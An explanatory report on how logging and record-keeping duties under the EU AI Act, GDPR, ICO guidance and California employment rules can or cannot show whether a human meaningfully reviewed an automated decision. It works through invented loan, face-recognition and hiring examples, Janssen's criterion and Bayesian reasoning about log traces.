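# Logging and record-keeping duties as evidence of how much AI decided

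## What logs record and what proof of human review would require

Logging and record-keeping duties are legal rules that require organisations to keep records of what their automated systems did and what people did with the results. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some AI systems to create such records automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration has rules for electronic records and signatures in the industries it oversees, and MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, requires firms to identify the person or algorithm behind a trade. Regulators and courts may also use these records to work out whether a person decided a case or accepted a machine's answer without considering it.

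Data protection law in the EU and the UK restricts significant decisions made by a machine alone, so whether a human took part can determine whether a company faces a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had told drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed. Its spokesperson told Reuters that company policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Proving that a human reviewed a particular driver's account would require different evidence from proving that such a policy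 exists.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A credit model recommends refusal, a clerk approves the recommendation, and the bank sends a letter. The bank's system might leave these lines, which are an invented example:

```
10:14:02  case=88213  system=credit-model-4.2  input=application-88213  output=REFUSE  risk_flag=none
10:41:17  case=88213  operator=clerk-07  event=CASE_OPENED
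10:42:05  case=88213  operator=clerk-07  event=APPROVED  outcome=REFUSE
10:42:06  case=88213  event=LETTER_SENT
```

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for software that looks for gaps in firms' compliance with the AI Act, lists six log fields: system identifier, timestamp, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags.

These lines are a log, a time-stamped record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. An audit trail is a log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. If a clerk later corrected the applicant's income, the audit trail would hold the clerk's identifier and the time of the correction. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running AI agents (programs that choose and carry out series of actions), reserves the term "audit record" for a piece of evidence with rules on how long to keep it, who may see it and how to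 protect it.

A sign-off is a recorded act by which a person approves a decision, such as the clerk's click at 10:42:05 or an electronic signature. In a substantive review, a person examines the relevant material, forms a judgement and could change the outcome. A sign-off without such a review is a nominal sign-off. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, calls this "ceremonial" and cites repeated warnings in the research literature that reviewers start to approve decisions this way when they have too much to review or when the machine's text is fluent.

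In the example, 48 seconds pass between opening and approval. In that time, a clerk who knows the product could read a short application, notice an existing debt and agree with the model. The log would contain the same four lines if the clerk had opened the case, answered a colleague's question and approved the application without reading it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on automated decision-making, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision significant enough for the legal restrictions to apply. The restrictions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO wants that person to have the training to understand the system and the authority to alter the decision, and to take the relevant data into account before the bank applies the decision to the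 applicant. It also tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to complete each one.

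### From an output to a judgement

The table lists the facts that a record can establish about a decision, from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

| What a record might establish | Trace in the loan log | What the software observes | What a reader must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system produced an output | `output=REFUSE` | The output and its time | Nothing, if the log is honest |
| An identified person acted | `operator=clerk-07` | Use of an account | That the account's owner was at the keyboard |
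| The person had the material on screen or opened it | `CASE_OPENED` | The opening of a file | That the person read it |
| Time passed | 48 seconds | The interval | That the person spent it on the case |
| The outcome changed | None: refusal before and after | A difference between output and result | Why the person changed it |
| The person formed a judgement | None | Nothing | All of it |

Most designs for approval records focus on identity and authority. The *OWASP AI Security Verification Standard*, a software security checklist quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), calls for the approver's identity, a timestamp, the parameters of the action and the outcome. A bank could meet that request without recording what the clerk saw. *AOS* also includes the information presented to the approver, the approver's authority and any modifications. This would help with the loan, because the log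 would show `CASE_OPENED` whether the clerk saw the full application or only a score above two buttons.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sets out a scheme for safety-critical work in which some deliverables require a recorded act by an identified, authorised person before release. Even with perfect records, the scheme guarantees only that such a person accepted the work. It does not establish whether the person was right, or whether the AI's advice improved the decision or made it worse.

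An override is a recorded human action that rejects or changes a system's output, or dismisses its warning. It shows that a clerk doesn't click "approve" on everything, but it doesn't prove that the clerk reviewed the case. A clerk can reverse a recommendation without reading the file, out of dislike for the model or to meet a target for overrides. A real review can also end without an override. The table's rows are in order of difficulty, but a review need not pass through every row, and the clerk who found the existing debt reviewed the case and changed nothing.

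Judgement leaves no direct trace. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* asks for a recorded rationale and the evidence consulted, so that a later reader has something to check against the file. If the clerk wrote "undeclared car loan, £240 a month" and the bank statements contain that payment, it is much more likely that the clerk really reviewed the case. Choosing "insufficient affordability" from a menu is little evidence of a review.

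People's tendency to defer to machines creates a further difficulty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, holds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. This test depends on the operator's reason for agreeing, and two operators could read the same pages for the same time and differ only in that reason. Careful examination doesn't rule out deference either. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which radiologists examined mammograms and still became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

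### Janssen's criterion

Janssen's technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026) offers a test to apply to a record before arguing over what it proves. The report is about AI agents, though he considers the structure general. The test covers "determinations", his term for yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record *E* answers a determination *D* if some procedure *f* takes only *E* and returns the true answer to *D* for every case in scope. Therefore, if two situations leave the same record but have different true answers, no such procedure exists.

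From this he derives two requirements. The record must include a typing, which assigns its events to the categories the law uses. It must also include the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority over what, which data came from which source, or whether a permission was still valid when it was used. A record that has neither can raise a suspicion but is not enough to establish a finding.

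One of his four worked determinations is "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had authority over the decision and enough time to use it. Two banks could have systems that write exactly the four lines above. At Bank A, clerks may reverse the model's recommendation, and the letter waits until they have decided. At Bank B, the clerk's account has permission to confirm refusals but not to reverse them, and the letter goes out at 10:42:06 whatever the clerk does. A human could intervene only at Bank A, but because the logs are identical, even an expert could not learn this from reading them.

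The smallest repair, in Janssen's analysis, is to add the state of the person's authority and the intervention window. In the loan log the line that opens the case might become:

```
10:41:17  case=88213  operator=clerk-07  role=HUMAN_REVIEWER  may_reverse=YES  letter_held_until=DECISION  event=CASE_OPENED
```

Here the `role` field gives the type, and the next two fields link the clerk's authority to this decision and to the time available. Bank B could not truthfully record the same line.

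The software could still write a false entry. Janssen claims only that his two features are necessary, and a record that has both may still be incomplete or false. Tamper-evidence makes later alteration detectable, but it does not detect an entry that was false from the start. A true entry can also mislead. `may_reverse=YES` would be accurate at a bank where clerks fear the consequences of reversing anything, and the EDPS lists such fear among the reasons operators leave outputs unchanged. Substantive review also requires more than the ability to intervene. The four determinations do not include whether the clerk examined the file and formed a judgement, and no extra field could record this, because the software never observed the clerk's thinking.

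The argument for the criterion follows closely from the definition of an answer, and Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if organisations' existing records already have the typing and the relations. Investigators also rarely work from a log alone. Reading the log alongside a table of staff permissions would distinguish Bank A from Bank B, and the criterion allows this because any functionally equivalent form counts. The criterion's practical value is probably in showing investigators what to ask for besides the log.

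Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases, the first using only an action log, the second using the log plus a graph of where the data came from, and the third using a record with both typing and relations. Panel members could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". If the first panel did as well as the third on relational questions, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen has published no results, and recruitment had not begun at the time of the report. He works through Apparens, a consultancy that sells AI governance services, and has disclosed a professional interest in the adoption of such specifications.

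### How far a trace should move belief

Few traces settle whether a review took place, but some should shift a reader's opinion, and probability theory gives a way to calculate by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the method, which remains a minority approach among legal scholars. Let *R* mean that the clerk carried out a substantive review, *N* that the clerk gave a nominal sign-off, and *T* that a certain trace is in the log. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then:

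$$\frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(N \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(T \mid N)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(N)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds of a real review before anyone looks at the trace. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the trace after a real review divided by its probability after a nominal one. Their product is the posterior odds.

A click on "approve" occurs in every real review that ends in agreement and in every nominal sign-off. Its probability is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing the click doesn't change the odds that the review was real.

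The click may still prove something else. Critics of the likelihood-ratio account of relevance give the example of a man whom a witness saw driving to a small town before a murder there. He says he was visiting his mother. The sighting is equally probable whether he is guilty or innocent, yet any judge would admit it because it helps to show that he was in town. Similarly, the click is relevant to whether someone used clerk-07's account to approve the refusal, but it doesn't help to show whether anyone reviewed it.

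Now suppose, with invented numbers, that clerks open the applicant's bank statements in 90% of real reviews and 20% of nominal ones. If a log records that the clerk opened them, the likelihood ratio in favor of a real review is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. A reader who starts at even odds moves to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, that the review was real.

The probability that a review was real also depends on how common real reviews are. If only one sign-off in ten at this bank follows a real review, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same trace raises the probability to just 33%. Concluding that a sign-off with the trace is 80% likely to be real, because nominal sign-offs leave the trace only 20% of the time, is the prosecutor's fallacy. A missing trace is evidence against a real review. On the same invented numbers, a log with no sign that the clerk opened the statements has a likelihood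 ratio of 0.1 / 0.8, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 11%.

Several traces that share a cause are weaker evidence together than they seem. The *Legal Probabilism* article gives the example of two cameras pointed at the same spot. Once the image from one is known, a matching image from the other adds little. Opening the bank statements and keeping the case on screen for longer are related in much the same way, because opening a document takes time. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence for a real review.

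The ratio can also fall over time. Once clerks learn that auditors check whether they opened the statements, some will open them and approve without reading. If the share of nominal sign-offs with the trace rose from 20% to 60%, the ratio would drop from 4.5 to 1.5. These percentages have to come from studies of how reviewers behave, including experiments on reading time and error detection, because the log doesn't show which sign-offs were nominal.

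### Many cases and one case

The question "How much did AI decide?" can be about a bank's decisions as a whole, such as how many of 10,000 loan decisions the model's recommendation settled. It can also be about one applicant, who wants to know whether anyone looked at her file. Janssen's criterion covers only questions about individual cases, and he expressly excludes statistical properties of a system's behaviour.

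Most of the available measures are statistical. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that institutions track how often operators override the system, measure their average reaction time, audit a sample of decision logs (10%, for example) and insert simulated anomalies to see whether operators respond. Such figures can reveal that a department has stopped reviewing, but they need careful interpretation. If clerks reversed 2 recommendations in 1,000, the model may be excellent or the clerks may be approving recommendations without checking them, and the override rate alone is not enough to determine which. Planted errors, deliberately wrong cases put among real ones, can help because the tester knows how many should have been reversed.

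Organisations' own accounts of how much AI decides are unreliable. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with regarded their hiring tools as decision support, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated decisions. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely. If respondents also regarded solely automated decisions as decision support, the true share would be higher.

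In Bayes' rule, the share of real reviews in a department is a natural basis for the prior odds that any one of its cases was really reviewed. But that share doesn't establish what happened in a particular case. Philosophers of law have long discussed cases in which statistics make liability highly probable, yet a verdict based on them alone still seems wrong. If a clerk signs off on 95 of every 100 files without reading them, the best guess about any one file is that it went unread, but the clerk may have read this applicant's file with care.

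It is just as unsafe to infer from an employer's usual practice that a person was involved in a particular decision. Under the ICO's draft guidance, reviewers should meet its criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not a substitute, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An employer whose managers weigh most applications carefully can still have taken a solely automated decision about the candidate marked red.

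## Automatic event logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with software for hiring, biometric identification and several other uses. From December 2027, a newly marketed credit model like the one in the loan example must therefore be able to write a log. This duty falls on the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, and a bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

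The data protection restrictions on automated decisions do not apply when a clerk is meaningfully involved, but the credit model must still be able to log its operation, even if clerks examine every refusal. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use.

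### What Article 12 requires of every high-risk system

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* provides that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This requirement concerns what the software can do, so a system with a working log function would satisfy it even if a bank had switched the function off. Other articles, however, oblige providers and deployers to keep the logs that a system generates.

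The second paragraph requires that a system be able to record events relevant to three purposes. One is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or which may lead to a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements), and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. At the bank, a relevant event might be a sudden rise in refusals for applicants from one district, or a switch to an untested version of the model.

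The logs also support post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how the system performs once customers are using it. Their last purpose is to help the deployer, here the bank, monitor the system in operation, which it must do by following the provider's instructions for use.

In the loan log, the line with the model's version, input and output clearly serves these purposes, but it is less clear whether the clerk's lines do. Article 12 has no general clause requiring a record of who reviewed an output, when, how long they took or why they agreed. The paragraph calls for traceability of the system's "functioning", and a provider could reconstruct how credit-model-4.2 functioned that morning without any record of clerk-07.

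The paragraph can arguably be read as requiring that the system be able to record overrides. If clerks used to reverse one refusal in fifty and now reverse one in five, the model may well have deteriorated, and a provider that monitors its performance would want to know. Overrides would then be relevant events. This argument seems right, but a count of overrides would satisfy it, without names or reasons. It also gives little reason to log cases in which the clerk agreed with the model, which is where nominal sign-offs occur.

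Article 12's third paragraph also counts against the broad reading, because it expressly requires reviewers' identities for one kind of system, which would be unnecessary if the second paragraph already required them for all. A regulator could reply that the third paragraph sets only a minimum and makes explicit for the most sensitive systems what others may also need. Even so, the provider is the first to judge which events are relevant, and it breaks no express rule by leaving out the clerk's name.

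### Face recognition and the two officers

The express rule on identities covers remote biometric identification. Systems of this kind identify people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. A phone that checks whether its owner is holding it falls outside the category. Article 12(3) lists what the log must contain at a minimum:

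- the start and end, with date and time, of each use of the system
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

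Suppose that police run face recognition at a railway station from 06:00 to 22:00. At 14:22:07 the system matches a passer-by to a man wanted for robbery. One officer taps "confirm" two seconds later. A second officer at the same desk, who has just watched the first, taps "confirm" two seconds after that, and a patrol stops the man. A log with only the required contents might look like this invented example:

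```
use_start=2028-03-14T06:00:00  use_end=2028-03-14T22:00:00
reference_database=wanted-persons-311
match_input=camera-04/frame-551902
verified_by=officer-217,officer-340
```

All the required items are there, and an auditor with a checklist would find nothing missing. The log doesn't show the four seconds, because Article 12(3) asks for the period of use and not for the time of each verification. The two periods can be very different. The draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines operational use as the continuous period during which the system is active and performing identification. Here that is 16 hours. (CEN is the European Committee for Standardization.)

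The log would have been identical if the officers had sat in separate rooms and compared the two faces for five minutes each. It could also have been identical if officer-340 had rejected the match, because the log must identify the people involved in the verification but need not record their answers. By Janssen's criterion, this log cannot establish even whether two people confirmed the match.

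| Fact about a review | Any high-risk system | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was in use | If relevant to the three purposes | Required |
| What input the reviewer had to check | If relevant to the three purposes | Required for matches |
| Who reviewed the output | No express rule | Required |
| When, and for how long | No express rule | No express rule |
| Whether the reviewer agreed | No express rule | No express rule |
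| Why | No express rule | No express rule |

A provider may record more, and many probably will. Two timestamps and two answers would reveal the four seconds and make a nominal sign-off much easier to suspect, but they would not show whether the officers verified the match separately, as Article 14(5) requires. The log would also need to record whether the second officer's screen displayed the first officer's answer, and even then it would not show whether the second officer had looked at the first officer's screen.

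Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes a little further than the article. It suggests that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient, so that the two-person rule doesn't cause unnecessary burden or delay. This implies that lawmakers expected the log to contain the verifications themselves, not just two names. But the recital doesn't call for any record of how carefully either person checked, and it allows one of them to be the person operating the system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

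The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are probably among the main users of remote biometric identification, so this exemption could matter a good deal. A log from an exempt system might contain one name or none, because the exemption lifts the requirement for two separate verifications without specifying a replacement. The Act separately forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. If only one officer checked the match, however, the log would hold less evidence of whether the police had complied.

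### The duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

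This duty covers some failures that a log would miss. In the earlier comparison, clerks at Bank B could confirm the model's refusals but not reverse them. If the provider had built the software that way, it would fall short of Article 14, and an inspector could discover this by trying to reverse a refusal. But if a clerk at Bank A can reverse a refusal, has read a warning about automation bias, and still approves the refusal without opening the file, the provider has complied with Article 14 because the clerk was able to oversee the model.

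*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific context. A checklist might include whether the person responsible for oversight has been made aware of automation bias, their tendency to overtrust AI outputs. A training certificate would probably satisfy that item. An experiment would be better evidence because it could measure how often reviewers using the software catch wrong outputs. Its result would still describe reviewers in general, not the clerk who handled a particular loan.

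The Act's technical documentation rules and Recital 71 do not clearly require proof that oversight took place. The technical documentation must assess the oversight measures that the system needs, but the provider writes it before the system goes on the market, when there are no decisions to review. Recital 71 offers a stronger basis for such a duty. It connects records with verifying that a system meets the Act's requirements, which include Article 14, so one could argue that logs should show oversight taking place. However, Article 14 sets a requirement for the system's design. An inspector verifies compliance with it by examining the interface, the instructions and the controls, which does not require knowing what any clerk did.

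Articles 12 and 14 are therefore better read narrowly, as not requiring proof that oversight took place in a given case. The names required in biometric logs come closest to such proof, but they show little more than that two accounts took part. The law firm DLA Piper warns that where reviewers have little time, information or practical authority, human review can become "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard". A provider could comply fully with both articles and still supply a system whose records make such a review look like real oversight.

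### What the draft standards would add

Article 12 leaves most of the content of a log open, and technical standards are meant to specify it. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on logging and human oversight. Once the Commission has reviewed such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. If the logging standard requires only a reviewer's name, a provider that records only the name will have a strong case that it complies.

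The logging standard, EN 18229-1, is still a draft. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, began in May 2026, and CEN's catalogue entry shows no later stage. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition fits the narrow reading of Article 12, since checking the model's version wouldn't reveal that a reviewer had approved everything unread.

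The examples of events near the start of the draft are also about the machine: changes in inputs, performance, security status and data quality. The list is open-ended, however, and two later clauses could cover the people involved. One is titled "Events for supporting deployer in monitoring system operation". If it covers overrides or approvals, banks could get the data they need from every provider to notice when clerks have stopped reversing the system's decisions. The other, in the part on remote biometric identification, is titled "Natural persons involved in review". It might require reviewers' answers and the times of their reviews as well as their names, or it might only repeat Article 12(3).

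The standard may in practice determine what evidence the police keep of a match, but the public preview of the draft gives only the titles of these two clauses, and the full text is for sale. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for greater openness about how such standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

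EN 18229-1 relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as supplying the technical specification and EN 18229-1 as tying it to the AI Act. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* on StandICT.eu, an EU-backed standards site, still lists it as a final draft.

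The 2025 draft of that standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers human involvement more fully. It groups the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and gives a "user override event" as an example entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes the oversight trigger as interventions by users or operators. It also lists user IDs among the information to log, "where privacy permits". A clerk who reverses a refusal has plainly intervened, but one who agrees with it may not have, in which case the trigger would capture overrides and miss the approvals that need explaining.

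Some of the 2025 draft's definitions would also make it harder to tell who decided. It defines "decisions" as choices or actions taken by the AI system, "either autonomously or through human-in-the-loop mechanisms", and gives the approval of a transaction as an example. A log that followed this wording could use the same label for a refusal that a clerk had examined for ten minutes and one that no person saw. Similarly, a "controller" who takes over a system can be an authorised human "or another external agent", so a logged change of controller does not necessarily mean that a person took over. Providers can avoid both problems by adding a field that records whether a human acted, similar to the `role` field in the repaired loan log.

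Human oversight has a separate draft, EN 18229-3. In December 2025, guidance from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still described logging, transparency and human oversight as the subjects of a single draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes clauses on testing for automation bias and on functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. For biometric systems, it adds "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", mechanisms for reviewers' independence, and documentation. The independence clause could address the officer who copies a colleague's answer if it requires the software to hide the first answer until the second officer has given theirs.

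None of these drafts yet gives providers the legal presumption. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the first standard for high-risk AI the Commission cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026. CEN's catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers of credit models will have about six months to adapt their logs before Article 12 applies to them, and the Commission must complete its own review in the same period.

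### When the duties begin

Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 12 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, hiring and biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

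The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 19 unchanged, including Article 19's duty on providers to keep their systems' logs, but it changes which systems these articles cover. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify cases in which product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit how all three articles apply in those cases. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act also calls for Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and these could still clarify whether Article 12 covers overrides.

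For the bank and the police, the transitional rule may matter more than either of the main start dates. A provider that lawfully puts a type and model of system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling units of it without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 12 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a face recognition system that police buy in 2027 may run until then without a log of which officers verified a match.

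## Records kept by organisations that use AI, and who can obtain them

A log can help a rejected applicant only if an organisation still has it and someone can make the organisation hand it over. The AI Act requires both providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep logs, but only those under their own control. The log for a bank's credit model is probably held by the vendor if the model runs on the vendor's servers, or by the bank if it runs on the bank's own machines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same start dates as for Article 12, so the deployer's duty begins in December 2027 for credit and hiring systems.

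### Six months, subject to other law

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same period for providers, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

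Secondary accounts can be unreliable on this point. *EU AI Act Article 12*, an online guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, places the deployer's duty in Article 26(5) and gives public authorities a one-year minimum that appears nowhere in that article. The ten-year period in Article 18 could also cause confusion, because it applies to the provider's technical documentation and related papers, not to logs.

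Neither article specifies when the six months begin. Because a system writes log entries continuously, the period probably runs separately for each entry. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so the period for the bank's log will depend largely on that law.

Both articles cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. In the loan example, the credit model may return a recommendation while a separate case-handling program records that clerk-07 opened the file and approved the refusal. The entries about the clerk would arguably fall outside the six-month duty, and the AI Act would not stop the bank from deleting them after a month. A regulator could argue that the model and the approval screen are one system, particularly if one provider sells them together. But if they are separate products, the Act gives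 more protection to evidence of what the model did than to evidence of what the clerk did.

### Other traces that deployers leave

Under Article 26(2), the bank must assign oversight of the model to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It might document this with a job description, a training certificate and a table of account permissions. These records might show that clerk-07 was qualified and could reverse a refusal, but not whether the clerk read this application.

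*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns against relying on an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, the events that should trigger an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of these are arrangements made in advance. The record of abnormal behaviour could show that a person stepped in, but it wouldn't cover a routine refusal.

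Monitoring under Article 26(5) produces evidence about many decisions at once. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If a monitoring report showed that clerks reversed about 40 refusals a month until March and none afterwards, it would lower the prior odds that a clerk really reviewed a refusal in April, although the model may simply have improved. A bank may not have such a report, because the Act treats financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law.

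Article 26(10) sets stricter requirements for face recognition and similar identification after the fact, as when police search stored footage for a burglar. Police must document each use in the relevant police file. When they are searching for a person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must also obtain authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

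A burglary file might contain a judge's authorisation, a still from the footage, the match and the names of two officers. The judge authorised the use of the system but didn't decide whether to accept the match. The Act doesn't specify what the police must write about each use, so the file may not explain how the officers compared the faces. However, it will probably be kept longer than a log that is stored for six months, and a defence lawyer could ask the officers about it. The police must also submit annual reports on their use of these systems, but the reports may combine several deployments and would rarely help with a single match.

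### A candidate who finds out after eight months

Suppose an employer in the EU buys new hiring software of the kind the ICO described, which marks candidates red, amber or green. The dates are invented:

- 10 January 2028: the software marks a candidate red and writes a log entry.
- 12 January: a recruiter clicks "reject", and the candidate receives an email.
- 10 July: the log entry is six months old.
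- 12 September: a former employee tells the candidate that software scored his application, and he asks the employer for its records.

He should have known earlier, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system in one of the Annex III categories makes or helps make decisions about them. But the paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't require the employer to describe the recruiter's part in the decision. A sentence in the application form would probably be enough, and he could easily have missed it.

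| Record | Likely holder | Position on 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Red score, with its time and the software version | Provider or employer | Either may have deleted it in July |
| Recruiter's opening of the file and click | Employer | No AI Act minimum if a separate program recorded them |
| Recruiter's appointment and training | Employer | Article 26 sets no period, but probably still on file |
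| Technical documentation | Provider | Must still exist, ten years from the software's launch |

The employer is more likely to still have records of the software and the recruiter's qualifications than of the decision itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the candidate to a copy of only the personal data about him that the employer still holds. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions. Without the log, the employer would have to write that explanation from the recruiter's memory or from company policy, and a statement that "our recruiters review every score" would be difficult to check.

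The candidate could argue that six months is too short for hiring software. The Act sets six months as the minimum but requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and deleting logs before a rejected candidate can complain seems inappropriate for software that rejects candidates. The employer could answer that the software's purpose is to select staff, not to help defend lawsuits. The candidate's argument seems stronger, but the Act doesn't settle the matter because it gives no method for working out what period is appropriate.

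The GDPR, however, allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act confirms that data protection law continues to apply. An employer with 20,000 applicants a year that kept everything for four years would hold the scores of about 80,000 people, most of whom would never complain. Someone could steal those scores, and the employer might be tempted to reuse them. Detailed logs also record how fast recruiters work, which is personal data too.

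An employer can justify longer storage much better by a specific need, such as the time limit for discrimination claims, than by a general wish to keep records in case they prove useful. The employer could also keep less about each person, for instance the score, the recruiter's written reason and a list of the documents opened, and delete the CV and any interview video. That would be less intrusive but would also weaken the evidence. If the recruiter wrote "no forklift licence", a later reader would need the CV to check whether that was true.

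### California's four years and its definition of human involvement

In California the same candidate would probably find his score on file. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced that, from 1 October 2025, employers must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. The previous period was two years, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025), a law firm's blog post that quotes the final text.

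Employers must keep the data that the system used, the data it produced, and the data used to develop or customise it for that employer. The rule also covers selection criteria, applications and other records that the employer creates or receives about an employment practice affecting an applicant. A log of the recruiter's clicks seems to fit that last category, even if a separate program wrote it. The rule is broader than the AI Act's duty, which covers only the high-risk system's own logs. But a duty to preserve records doesn't require anyone to create them, so if the software never recorded whether the recruiter opened the file, the employer has no record of that to keep for four years.

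The rule is meant to expose discrimination. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), written when the rule was still a proposal, the California Civil Rights Council justified keeping system data because such data often help to show whether decisions treated protected groups differently. It added that employers often don't know the details of the systems they use, because vendors hold that information and treat it as a trade secret. It cited a 2017 case in which a vendor refused to disclose its algorithms to the Houston school district, which was using them to score teachers and could not verify the scores. A similar problem arises under the AI Act, which requires deployers to keep logs only if the logs are "under their control", so a deployer can comply fully and still have no log to show.

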